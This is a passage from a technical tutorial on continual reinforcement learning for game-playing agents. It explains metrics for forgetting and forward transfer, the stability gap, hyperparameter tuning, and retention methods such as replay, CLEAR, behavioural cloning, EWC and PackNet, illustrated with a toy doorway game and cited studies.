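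Powers and colleagues instead measure how much performance is lost during each stage separately, which helps to find the cause. In the example, performance on level 1 fell by 0.50 during stage 2 and only 0.10 during stage 3, so a trainer who wants to preserve it should look first at stage 2, when the agent was learning level 2.

### Three kinds of forward transfer

Wołczyk and colleagues measure forward transfer by how quickly the agent learns a new task. They plot its success rate over the whole stage and take the area under this curve (AUC), divided by the length of the stage. The result is simply the average success rate during training. They then compare it with the AUC of an agent that learned the same task from scratch:

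forward transfer = (AUC − baseline AUC) / (1 − baseline AUC)

If the agent averages 0.60 and the baseline 0.50, forward transfer is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, meaning that earlier training produced a fifth of the possible improvement. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses the same type of measure.

The score cannot exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1 on an easy level. An agent that learns nothing scores −1 if the baseline AUC is 0.50, and −4 if it is 0.80. A single easy level where the agent gets stuck can therefore dominate the average.

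A measure that needs less computation is the agent's score on a level before it trains there. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity* uses R(j − 1, j) minus the score of an untrained agent. If untrained agents score zero in the example, the values for levels 2 and 3 are 0.00 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.025. Powers and colleagues also prefer a measure without separate baseline agents, since training those roughly doubles the computation. But in games, this kind of measure misses much of what an agent has learned, because an agent may have learned to jump and dodge in level 1 and still fail every attempt at level 2 until it has practised there.

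*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) compares an agent's score just after training on a task with the score of an agent trained only on that task. If agents trained only on level 2 or only on level 3 each scored 0.90, forward transfer in the example would be −0.075. The paper interprets a negative value as a loss of plasticity, but unhelpful habits from earlier levels could also cause it. One agent could produce all three results if it starts slightly ahead, learns quickly and levels off too early.

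Large pretrained models need a further test because they can often do tasks they were not trained on. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of pretrained robot models, therefore also tests the final policy on tasks outside the sequence.

### Baselines

A final average of 0.57 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Training a separate agent from scratch on each level shows whether the earlier levels helped or hindered learning. Sequential fine-tuning is the usual lower baseline and joint training is the usual upper one, although joint training requires unlocking all the levels at the start.

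Wołczyk and colleagues ran fine-tuning, joint training and several retention methods on 20 robot-arm tasks, made up of the same ten tasks repeated twice. L2 penalises changes to all old weights equally, and Perfect Memory keeps all past experience in the replay buffer. The third column of the table adds the final average score and the average loss from the first two columns, which gives the average score just after training on each task.

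| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |
| Joint training | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Joint training, rewards rescaled | 0.65 | – | – | – |

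Fine-tuning is the lower baseline only for retention. It learned the tasks almost as well as PackNet and had the best forward transfer in the table. Joint training is not a true upper limit, since PackNet beat it by a wide margin. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that joint training does poorly because the tasks' rewards differ in size, and rescaling the rewards helped.

They also estimated how much forward transfer a good method should achieve. For each task, they found the earlier task that helped most when an agent trained on just those two in a row, then averaged the transfer across these best pairs. The result was 0.46, more than twice what any method achieved.

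A world without separate levels needs another kind of baseline. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) stopped agents from learning halfway through a run in which the rewards kept switching. The frozen agents did worse than those that continued learning, confirming that the agents had still been adapting. If freezing had made no difference, the test would have shown little about continual learning.

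### Ways a score can mislead

- An agent may forget little because it learned little. Perfect Memory's forgetting of 0.07 looks excellent beside fine-tuning's 0.73, but it averaged only 0.19 just after training and had almost nothing to lose. Forgetting should always appear next to the scores on the diagonal.
- An average can hide a lost level. Success rates of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.00 also average 0.57. If every defeat sends the agent back to the start, the final agent in the worked example finishes all three levels in about 14% of attempts (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80). Without forgetting, it would finish in 61%.
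- Percentages can exaggerate small changes. Powers and colleagues divide each loss by the agent's best score on the task, so a drop from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as 50% forgetting. They warn that their scores mean less on the household tasks of CHORES, where all agents did badly.
- A single number for a long sequence can hide a trend. Fine-tuning's forward transfer in *Continual World* was 0.32 on the first ten tasks and 0.08 on the second ten, although the agent had met all of those tasks before.
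- A low score doesn't prove that the skill is gone, as the doorway agent's quick relearning showed.

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, looked for such quick relearning in image classifiers. After each task, they tested the network on every task in the sequence, before and after training it on up to ten examples. Before this extra training, networks trained by plain sequential fine-tuning often did little better than guessing on old tasks. After five examples, they recovered much of their accuracy and came close to networks that had replayed old data throughout. They improved much less on tasks they had never seen, so they were recovering old knowledge and not just learning quickly.

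Game-playing agents may behave differently, because five labelled images include the right answers, whereas five failed attempts at a level may not include the right actions. The same test is still easy to run on them by retraining a copy of the final agent on each old level and counting the steps it needs to regain its former score.

### The stability gap

The worked table has one row per stage, so it can't show what happened within a stage. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) describes earlier work by De Lange and colleagues, who tested classifiers during training as well as at the end of each task. They found that performance on old tasks dropped sharply just after a new one began, then partly or fully recovered, a pattern called the stability gap. An agent that recovers fully by the end of a stage can have a large stability gap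 and still show no forgetting by the usual formula.

In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) added a measure for such drops in reinforcement learning. Final Transfer is the change in score from the start of a stage to its end, and Worst Transfer is the change from the start to the lowest point. They trained DQN agents four times through a sequence of five MiniHack rooms. Training on the fifth room raised plain DQN's scores by an average of 0.61, but at their lowest point they were 0.24 below their starting level, on a scale where 10 is the best return on a task. In a fruit-catching game, five methods had positive Final Transfer but strongly negative Worst Transfer.

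Plain DQN got worse at the first room while training on it for the second time. Poole and colleagues suspect this happened because the replay buffer was still full of experience from the fifth room. A formula that measures only performance lost on earlier tasks would not count this as forgetting, because the first room was the current task.

These agents were tested every 60,000 steps, five times per stage, so the tests could easily miss a short collapse. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tracked performance much more closely on two small control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by choosing between two actions, pushing the cart left or right. InvertedPendulum is similar, but the agent can vary the force continuously.

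The agent observes four numbers in each problem. To create three tasks, the researchers multiplied these numbers by a different random orthogonal matrix for each task, which rotates or reflects the observations without losing information. They also appended three numbers that identify the task. The physics, actions and rewards stayed the same. They trained DQN and a version of SAC for discrete actions (SAC-D) on CartPole, and SAC and the related method DDPG on InvertedPendulum. All four methods could learn the three tasks together but forgot catastrophically when fine-tuned on them one after another.

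In the main experiment, the agents kept training on old tasks as new ones were added, first on task 1, then on tasks 1 and 2, and finally on all three. Each task had its own replay buffer and supplied an equal share of the data for every update. After each switch, the researchers emptied the buffers, reset the optimizer (the procedure that uses errors to adjust the weights) and collected 1,000 new steps from each task before training resumed. They then tested all the tasks every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps and every 250 steps after that, with 15 episodes per test.

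Each of the four algorithms' performance on old tasks dropped sharply and substantially after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully. The curves average results over 50 seeds, none of which the researchers had used to choose the learning rates.

The drops persisted when the researchers kept the optimizer state and the buffer instead of resetting them. Resets could have caused drops because a reset optimizer can behave erratically at first and a nearly empty buffer offers little variety. Restarting the exploration schedule at each switch did not remove the drops either, even though DQN otherwise explores less when new tasks arrive, because it takes many random actions early in training and few later. The pattern also remained with the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the runs, so it was not just the result of a few disastrous runs pulling down the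 average.

The researchers then tested whether the agent had to pass through poorly performing weights to learn the new task. They built a series of networks on the straight line between the weights saved at the end of stage 1 and those saved at the end of stage 2, for example with every weight a quarter or half of the way across. They tested each network on task 1, and did the same for stages 2 and 3. For SAC and SAC-D, the networks along the line did about as well on task 1 as the saved ones, even though performance had dropped steeply during training. For DQN and DDPG, performance dropped markedly along the line. In every algorithm except DQN, performance dropped more during training than along the line.

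The doorway game shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has mastered level 1 with weights (0.5, 0.5), and every update now adds the corrections from both levels. At first, level 1 has no error and contributes no correction, so level 2 alone moves the weights to (−0.25, 0.5). The estimate for level 1 falls from 1 to 0.25. Level 1 now has an error, so it contributes a correction to the next update. Its estimate rises to about 0.63 after the second update and passes 0.9 after the ninth, while the weights approach (−1, 2), which solve both levels. If the weights had moved in a straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 2), they would always have added up to 1, and the estimate for level 1 would have stayed correct.

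For SAC and SAC-D, then, learning the new task didn't require the drop. The line doesn't provide a training method, since it can't be drawn until its endpoint is known. For DQN and DDPG, the line doesn't settle whether the drop was necessary, because a good curved path may exist. The tasks were small and differed only in how the agent observed them. The researchers also chose the learning rates for the best final performance, so settings chosen to keep performance steady might produce smaller drops.

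*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that phasing in the new task gradually makes the drop much smaller, which suggests that the first updates after a switch cause much of the drop.

A temporary drop may not matter if the agent trains in private and only the final version plays. It matters more in a locked game, where the agent has to get through level 1 to practise level 2. Pusch and colleagues avoided this difficulty by collecting experience from every task directly. Frequent testing takes time, so a sensible compromise is to test often just after a switch and less often later.

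### How many seeds?

Wołczyk and colleagues typically used 20 seeds, Poole and colleagues 10, and Tang and colleagues 30. Powers and colleagues used 20 seeds for Procgen but only three for the slow CHORES environments, where one method had a forgetting score of −2.2 with a standard error of 2.2. That could mean anything from a large improvement on old tasks to no effect.

An average can also be far from the result of most individual runs. In experiments by Poole and colleagues, one replay-based method averaged a return of 0.53 on the first MiniHack room, but some runs did very well and others failed entirely, with few in between. Plotting each run separately shows this split, which matters because someone training a single agent probably cares more about the chance of failure than about the average.

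### The dispute over tuning

In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) join Meinert and colleagues in objecting to the common practice of tuning settings on the complete task sequence. Both groups argue that it uses information a deployed agent would not have. Mesbahi and colleagues propose trying each combination of settings for only the first k percent of the agent's lifetime, choosing the best one, and then running the agent for its full lifetime with those settings unchanged.

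One test used a catching game that lasted 10 million steps and swapped two entries of the observation every 10,000 steps. DQN agents tuned on the first 1% of steps learned quickly and then collapsed. Tuning on that 1% had selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning over the whole lifetime. The same thing happened in a version of CartPole whose rules never changed, so settings that work well in a short run may fail in a long one even without new tasks.

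Several techniques for preserving plasticity reduced the collapse. A later version of the paper, *Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that all algorithms succeed equally when tuned over the whole lifetime, while algorithms designed for continual learning do better than standard ones when tuning is limited. If so, the usual practice of lifetime tuning hides the differences that benchmarks should measure. Tang and colleagues have adopted the proposal to limit tuning and tune on the first 10% of each run.

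*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compared tuning on the whole sequence with four more realistic procedures in image classification and found that none was consistently better. Even tuning on the first task alone did about as well, which is surprising because tuning on one task cannot measure forgetting. It also takes much less computation. With ten settings and 20 tasks, it requires training on a task about 30 times instead of 200. The paper concludes that researchers should stop tuning on the whole sequence, but also that popular benchmarks may be too easy to distinguish good tuning from bad.

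*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) tuned classifiers on one task sequence and tested them on another built from different data. In more than 8,000 experiments, most leading methods failed to reproduce their published performance. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who tuned and tested on the same sequence. Hyperparameters chosen on the first task may work for the rest of that sequence but fail on a new one.

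A studio that trains a game-playing agent on a fixed list of levels and then ships it can fairly tune the agent's settings on the whole list, because players only meet the finished agent. If the agent has to keep learning as new levels come out, the studio should tune the settings on existing levels and judge them by how well the agent does on later ones.

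## Keeping old skills while training on a new level

Retention methods change the training procedure to preserve the agent's performance on earlier tasks. Most belong to one of four families. Replay keeps training the agent on stored experience from old levels. Cloning trains the network to reproduce its old choices on stored screens. Weight penalties discourage changes to the weights that old levels depend on. Parameter isolation gives each level some weights that later levels can't change. All four can prevent forgetting under favourable conditions, but they require more storage, require a larger network or make the next level harder to learn.

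### Replaying stored experience

Replay mixes old experience into the training data. If a share p of the data comes from earlier levels, training minimises

loss = (1 − p) × loss on new experience + p × loss on old experience

The alternating updates in the doorway game were replay with p = 0.5. They led to the weights (−1, 2), which are correct in both levels. When training on level 2 disturbs the estimate for level 1, the stored example produces an error, and correcting it raises w2, which has no effect in level 2.

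DQN and SAC already have a replay buffer, but when it fills up they usually discard the oldest experience first, so data from old levels eventually disappears. Reservoir sampling instead keeps a random sample of all experience so far. It assigns each new piece of experience a random number between 0 and 1, and a full buffer keeps the pieces with the highest numbers. After ten levels of equal length, each level fills about a tenth of the buffer.

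Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well an ordinary buffer protects old skills. A simulated car learned to park in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces angled at 25 degrees, then 50 degrees, and finally in parallel spaces, with 500,000 training steps per task. The researchers compared PPO, SAC and Drama, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and trains a PPO policy inside it. PPO and Drama got drastically worse at perpendicular parking as soon as the second task began, but SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million.

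SAC's buffer held one million steps. It still contained all the data from perpendicular parking at step 1 million, half of it at step 1.25 million, and none by step 1.5 million. The timing of the decline therefore fits the buffer explanation. The networks also had enough capacity for all four tasks, because when the researchers picked a task at random for each episode, all three agents did about as well as agents trained on a single task. The averages come from five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama. Parallel parking was hard for all three agents even when they trained on nothing else, so the study is mainly informative about the other tasks.

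A larger buffer may only delay the decline. Using *CRoSS*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Denker and Gepperth (2026) trained a DQN agent to move a robot arm to ten positions, with 5,000 steps of training for each. When trained on any one of these tasks alone, the agent reached 100% success with a buffer of only 200 steps. After training on all ten in sequence, its average success rate was about 11% with a buffer of 5,000 steps, 23% with 10,000 and 39% with the largest buffer.

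The paper gives the size of that largest buffer as 50,000 steps beside the final scores and 20,000 everywhere else. The 20,000 figure is probably right, since it appears in both the description of the experiment and the detailed results. If the buffer did hold 50,000 steps, it kept all the data from the ten tasks of 5,000 steps each, and the agent still failed most of the time. Forgetting also wasn't the only problem, because a table of success rates by task shows that the agent scored zero on three of the ten tasks immediately after training on them.

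The longer sequences in *CRoSS* show the delay more clearly. In one, a small wheeled robot follows coloured lines through 150 tasks, and in the simplest version its buffer holds about five tasks' worth of experience. The robot's average reward on the first task was 1.59 just after training and still 1.49 after ten tasks, but it had dropped to 0.33 after 70 and −0.32 after 150.

Denker and Gepperth add that a larger buffer slows the learning of new tasks when the agent samples uniformly from it, because new experience then makes up a smaller and smaller share of each batch. Keeping that share constant avoids the problem.

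### CLEAR: replay with a fixed share of new experience

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEAR, a method that usually takes half of its training data from current play and half from a buffer of past experience. CLEAR is an actor-critic method, so the agent learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) and uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

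Old experience came from an old policy, so CLEAR adjusts its influence with a ratio:

ratio = probability of the stored action under the current policy / its probability when the agent took it

For example, if the agent once jumped with probability 0.5 and would now jump with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the memory counts for a fifth as much. CLEAR also caps the ratio so that a single memory can't dominate. A drawback of this correction is that the agent learns less from a memory of a good move the more it has forgotten that move.

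CLEAR therefore adds two further losses on the replayed half. Let μ(a) be the probability that the old policy gave to action a in a stored situation, and π(a) the probability that the current policy gives it:

policy cloning loss = sum over actions of μ(a) × log[μ(a) / π(a)]

value cloning loss = (current value estimate − old value estimate)²

Suppose the old policy jumped with probability 0.9 and otherwise stood still. The policy cloning loss is about 0.37 if the current policy jumps with probability 0.5, and about 3.8 if it jumps with probability 0.01. The penalty grows steeply as the agent stops using a move it used to rely on. Keeping the current policy close to the old one also keeps the ratios near 1, so old experience remains useful.

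Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR by cycling repeatedly through three tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D environments. The scores below are average rewards over the whole run, including periods when the agent was training on another task.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Using keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks together | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
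| One after another, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| CLEAR with the smallest buffer | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

Replay alone prevented most of the loss, and adding the cloning losses raised the scores further on all three tasks. The smallest buffer held 5 million of the agent's 900 million frames, about 0.6%, and with reservoir sampling this was nearly enough. Rolnick and colleagues also inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence. CLEAR learned it equally well whether it came early or late, but an agent that trained only on replayed data did worse the later the task came.

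Each experiment had only three runs, and the cycle gave the agent regular practice on every task, which a game that never returns to level 1 would not do. Copying the old choices, or protecting them in any other way, will also slow the agent down if an update to the game changes what the buttons do.

Nolle and colleagues argue that replay may not suit on-policy methods such as PPO, because the buffer contains the choices of outdated policies. This is a good reason not to train PPO on old data without correction. But CLEAR's results suggest that an actor-critic agent can use old data if it corrects for the difference between the old and current policies and keeps the current policy from drifting.

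### Copying the old policy

Cloning can also work alone, without old rewards. When the agent finishes a level, the trainer samples some of the screens it met there and records the probabilities that the finished policy gives to each action. Training on later levels then minimises

loss = loss on the new level + c × average policy cloning loss on the stored screens

where c sets the strength of the protection. This requires a small store of screens and probabilities, plus an additional pass through the network at each update.

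Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The two overlap here because the network copies an earlier version of itself. *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning with Task-Agnostic Policy Distillation* (Hafez, 2024) describes Progress & Compress, which uses two networks. An active network learns the new task using features from a second network, the knowledge base. Distillation then transfers the new skill into the knowledge base, while a weight penalty protects the old skills there. The two networks stay the same size however many tasks arrive. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress without being told when the game changed.

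In the doorway game, cloning would store the level 1 features (1, 1) and the output 1, and would lead to the same weights as replay. The two methods differ if the agent leaves level 1 too early. With a step size of 0.25 instead of 0.5, one update raises the level 1 estimate only to 0.5. If a lucky run then opens level 2, cloning preserves that estimate, while replay keeps moving it towards 1 because it still has the original reward. In a game that unlocks the next level after a single success, it is better to record the agent's choices only after it clears the old level reliably.

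### What changed after the Continual World comparison

Cloning has produced its best results on the robot-arm tasks of Continual World. In the 2021 comparison described earlier, PackNet clearly performed best, and Perfect Memory, which replayed all past experience, did badly. Wołczyk and colleagues also tested two other weight penalties, MAS and VCL, which scored 0.51 and 0.48. A-GEM, which adjusts each update so that it doesn't conflict with stored examples, scored 0.07, barely above sequential fine-tuning.

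That ranking changed in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022), which added behavioural cloning and examined how the agent explores. SAC normally begins each task with 10,000 steps of random actions. The researchers instead tried every old policy on the new task and used the most successful one to collect this early data. The table gives the final average success rate on the same 20 tasks.

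| Retention method | Random actions at first | Best old policy at first |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.83 | 0.87 |

ClonEx-SAC, which also did well in the Doom experiments described earlier, combines cloning with the better exploration. Its forward transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.18 for PackNet. This is close to the 0.55 that the researchers estimated a method could achieve by always starting from the most helpful earlier task. The better exploration also helped EWC, which gained 0.11 without any change to how it protects old skills. An agent that already knows how to jump and dodge will collect more useful experience in a new level than one that presses buttons at random.

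Replaying all the raw experience failed again, with a score of 0.09. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect this is because raw replay forces the critic to fit every task at once. SAC needs its critic only while training on the current task, so the critic can forget old tasks as long as the actor remembers them. When they added cloning for the critic as well, a weight of only 0.001 lowered the final score on ten tasks from 0.82 to 0.77, and stronger cloning lowered it further.

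The advice to protect only the actor is therefore well supported for SAC on these tasks, but it may not hold everywhere. CLEAR also clones the value estimates and does well, and a critic that has forgotten level 1 must relearn it if the game returns there. Raw replay doesn't always fail either. An agent that stored everything scored 0.89 on the four-task Doom sequences. A trainer who replays raw experience should check the scores just after each stage, because Perfect Memory failed mainly because it could hardly learn the new tasks.

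### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old experience once a level is over. At the end of the level, the trainer saves the weights and estimates how important each one is. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the agent's actions depend on the weight. Training on the next level then minimises

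loss = loss on the new level + (λ/2) × sum over weights of importance × (weight − saved weight)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With several old levels, EWC adds one such sum for each.

In the doorway game, both features are 1 in level 1, so the estimate depends equally on both weights and each has an importance of 1. The saved weights are (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the first update on level 2 moves w1 to −0.25, as it did without the penalty. The next update would lower w1 by another 0.375, but the penalty now raises it by the same amount, so the weights stay at (−0.25, 0.5). The estimate is 0.25 in level 1, where the correct value is 1, and −0.25 in level 2, where the correct value is −1. Both estimates are wrong, but their signs are right by a small margin, so the agent still acts correctly.

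A different penalty strength doesn't solve the problem:

| λ | Final weights | Estimate in level 1 (correct: 1) | Estimate in level 2 (correct: −1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.86, 0.5) | −0.36 | −0.86 | Stops at the door in level 1 |
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 | Acts correctly in both |
| 10 | (0.36, 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.36 | Walks into the pit in level 2 |

The agent acts correctly in both levels only if λ is between 0.5 and 2, and no value of λ makes both estimates correct. The weights (−1, 2) would make both correct, but EWC can't reach them because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Raising w2 by the same amount that w1 is lowered would prevent any harm to level 1, but EWC still penalizes both changes.

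The full Fisher matrix also records how pairs of weights act together. In this example all four of its entries are 1, and the penalty becomes

(λ/2) × (change in w1 + change in w2)²

Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 2) changes w1 by −1.5 and w2 by 1.5, so the penalty is zero. Training on level 2 with this penalty reaches (−1, 2) for any positive λ, and both estimates are correct there. But a network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

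Even the diagonal version accumulates. After 50 levels, ordinary EWC has 50 sets of saved weights and 50 sets of importances, each as large as the network. Online EWC keeps only the latest weights and a running total:

new total importance = decay × old total importance + importance for the latest level

With a decay below 1, the oldest levels gradually lose protection, which can help in long sequences. In the hundred-kitchen experiment described earlier, ordinary EWC eventually became too rigid to learn, while online EWC continued to do well.

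The parking studies show that EWC can achieve little when the tasks need the same weights. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with EWC on the four parking tasks in sequence. The agent forgot less than plain PPO but still lost much of its skill at earlier tasks. In the 2026 study by Nolle and colleagues, plain PPO had a backward transfer of −0.904, meaning that its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of about 90 percentage points. The best of five EWC settings improved this to −0.764. Raising λ from 1 to 10 didn't reduce forgetting and halved forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031.

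These experiments tried values of λ only from 0.5 to 10, which is a narrow range because the right λ depends on the size of the importances. *RECALL*, a 2026 study of a pretrained robot model, used a λ of a trillion and reports that EWC then preserved old skills but limited new learning. A wider search might have found a penalty strong enough to stop the forgetting, but the doorway example suggests that the agent would then have had trouble learning the next parking task.

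In the 2025 study, Nolle and colleagues also mapped how important each weight in the network's first layer was. Agents trained on a single task each relied on somewhat different weights, but the agent trained on the sequence used largely the same weights for every task, the ones that mattered for perpendicular parking. They suggest that the first features may have been useful for all the tasks, or that the agent may have kept using them because they were already there. The second explanation fits their finding that an agent that began with parallel parking learned none of the four tasks successfully. In either case, few weights are unimportant enough for EWC to let them change freely.

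EWC prevented forgetting much better in Continual World, where each task had its own output head and the researchers tuned the penalty for the best final result on the sequence. But its scores just after each task showed that the agent had kept its old skills largely by giving up some of the new ones.

### Giving each level its own weights

Progressive networks add a new network, called a column, for each level and freeze all earlier columns. The new column receives features from the old ones through connections between them, so it can use what the agent learned before without changing it. The agent keeps its old skills as long as it uses the right column for each level.

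The drawback is that the network grows with every level. If every new column connects to all earlier ones at full width, the tenth column needs about ten times as many connections between its hidden layers as the first, and ten columns together need about 55 times as many as one. Narrower connections slow this growth but don't stop it. The growth may be acceptable for five levels of a game, but it makes the method a poor choice for a game that adds a new level every week.

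PackNet fits several levels into one network:

1. Train the free weights on the new level.
2. Keep the most important of them, usually the largest, and set the others to zero.
3. Retrain the kept weights briefly to recover from the loss of the others, then freeze them.
4. Release the remaining weights for the next level, which can use the frozen weights but can't change them.
5. When the agent plays an old level, switch off all weights added since.

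In the doorway game, suppose PackNet keeps w2 after level 1. Retraining raises w2 to 1, which makes the level 1 estimate correct without w1. Training on level 2 then changes w1 to −1, which gives the correct estimate there because w2 has no effect on that level. To play level 1 again, the agent switches off w1 and gets an estimate of 1. If it isn't told which level it is in and leaves both weights on, the level 1 estimate is −1 + 1 = 0, and the agent stands still at a safe door.

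The outcome is worse if PackNet keeps w1 instead. Retraining sets w1 to 1 and freezes it. Only w2 is free in level 2, but its feature is always 0 there, so the estimate stays at 1 and the agent walks into the pit however long it trains. A large network is less likely to run out of useful weights after one level, but it can still do so as more of them are frozen.

In Continual World, PackNet took only 15% more time than fine-tuning and needed 50% more parameters. Its main limitation is that the designer has to know the number of tasks in advance, because each task gets a fixed share of the network. With 20 equal shares, each task gets 5%, leaving nothing for a twenty-first. Wołczyk and colleagues also found that PackNet got worse during the second half of their sequence, although that half repeated the ten tasks from the first and should have needed no new weights. PackNet doesn't detect when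 an apparently new level is one it has already learned.

### Replay through a learned world model

An agent with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of its actions, can practise old levels inside that model. Drama's results in the parking study show that having such a model is not enough to keep old skills. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) offers a likely reason. In that study, a world-model agent was trained on four small grid-world tasks with a buffer that never discarded anything. At the end of training, the model still predicted the old rewards accurately, but the policy had lost one of the tasks, the same one in all three runs.

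Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined play. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not restore the lost skill in any of the three runs, but cloning the best quarter of the imagined attempts restored it in all three. Cloning them regularly during training preserved all four tasks in every run and used about 15% more computation. Cloning the agent's real successes also preserved all four, but the agent scored 0.68 on the hardest task instead of 0.82.

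This result comes from three runs in very simple worlds, and the method still needs a buffer because the agent starts its imagined play from stored episodes. But it agrees with the results for CLEAR and ClonEx-SAC, where copying old behaviour also helped when access to old data was not enough.

### Is a recurrent network with replay enough?

Caccia, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* that a much simpler agent, 3RL, can rival methods that rely on task labels. 3RL combines replay with a recurrent network that gives the policy and the critic a summary of recent states, actions and rewards. Without a label, the agent has to infer the task from this summary. On ten robot-arm tasks from Continual World and a sequence of 20 from the same simulator, 3RL did better than replay agents that received labels or had separate heads. On the longer sequence, it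 also matched the same kind of agent trained on all tasks together.

The researchers tested several explanations. The recurrent network didn't help when the agent learned each task separately, and it didn't make the weights more stable. But 3RL learned new tasks faster than the other continual agents, and its updates for different tasks conflicted less. These results support the idea that the network recognises familiar parts of a new task, such as grasping a handle, and adjusts when the rest is different.

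The results are surprising, but they don't make specialised methods unnecessary. In the ten-task sequence, the continual agents learned only four tasks, and separate agents still performed best on individual tasks. The main comparison included neither PackNet nor EWC. The method also still needs task labels, because the training program keeps a separate buffer for each task and must store new experience in the right one.

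Another objection to 3RL is that its buffers grow with every task, and so does the work of replaying them. On its tenth task, an agent that gives equal time to every task spends 90% of its updates on old ones. Caccia and colleagues limited this share to 80%. Unlimited storage also removes much of the difficulty that continual learning is meant to address, an objection Pan and colleagues make to any method that keeps all data and a model for every task.

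The storage needed depends on the observations. Each observation in Continual World is only 12 numbers, so 20 million steps fit into a few gigabytes. The Doom agent stored images and needed over 500 GB for only four tasks. A fixed reservoir would limit the storage, and CLEAR's results with a small buffer suggest that the agent might lose little. But CLEAR had only a few tasks to remember, and a reservoir of fixed size holds less of each level as the number of levels grows. The 0.6% of the data that was enough for CLEAR may not be enough for a hundred levels.

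### Choosing a method

| Method | What the trainer stores | Cost as levels are added | Information about levels | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old experience, including rewards | More storage, or fewer examples of each level | None with a reservoir | Old levels leave the buffer, or the new level gets too little training |
| Cloning | Old screens and action probabilities | A little more storage per level | When a level ends, unless the agent records as it plays | The agent preserves its old mistakes |
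| EWC | Old weights and their importances | Two more network-sized sets per level; constant for the online version | When a level ends | The agent forgets, or can't learn the next level |
| PackNet | A record of which weights belong to which level | Free weights run out | Current level and total number of levels | No useful weights remain |
| Progressive networks | All old columns | The network grows at every level | Current level | The network becomes too large |

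For most games, cloning is a good method to try first. It needs little storage, works with an on-policy agent such as PPO, and has the strongest results in Continual World. At first, the trainer should clone only the actor. Whenever the agent improves at an old level, the trainer should record its new action probabilities for that level.

If the agent uses DQN or SAC, it already has a replay buffer, which is the obvious place to start. It takes little programming to switch the buffer from discarding the oldest experience to reservoir sampling, and to reserve about half of each batch for the current level. Cloning can be added if the agent still forgets. Replay also has an advantage when the agent can't be told where one level ends and the next begins. *ARROW* (2026) notes that EWC and methods with separate modules need that information.

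PackNet makes sense when the trainer can't store old screens, the list of levels is fixed and the agent always knows the current level. Progressive networks suit a short list of very different levels, especially if any loss of old skill is unacceptable. EWC is the fallback when the trainer can't keep old data or extra columns and doesn't know how many levels will come. In that case, it makes sense to use the online version and try penalty strengths across several powers of ten.

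If a designer changes an old level, the trainer has to delete or replace whatever preserves the agent's skill on the old version, whether stored experience, cloned choices or frozen weights, and let the agent practise the level again.

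## Protecting skills for levels the agent cannot yet reach

Suppose an agent plays all ten levels of a game well, and the designers then add two new levels at the beginning. If the agent trains from the new starting point, it sees only the new levels for a long time, and every update changes weights that the old levels depend on. By the time it gets through the new levels, it may have to learn the old ones again. This forgetting is a problem even if the trainer only wants the agent to reach the end, because the agent must still play the old levels to get there.

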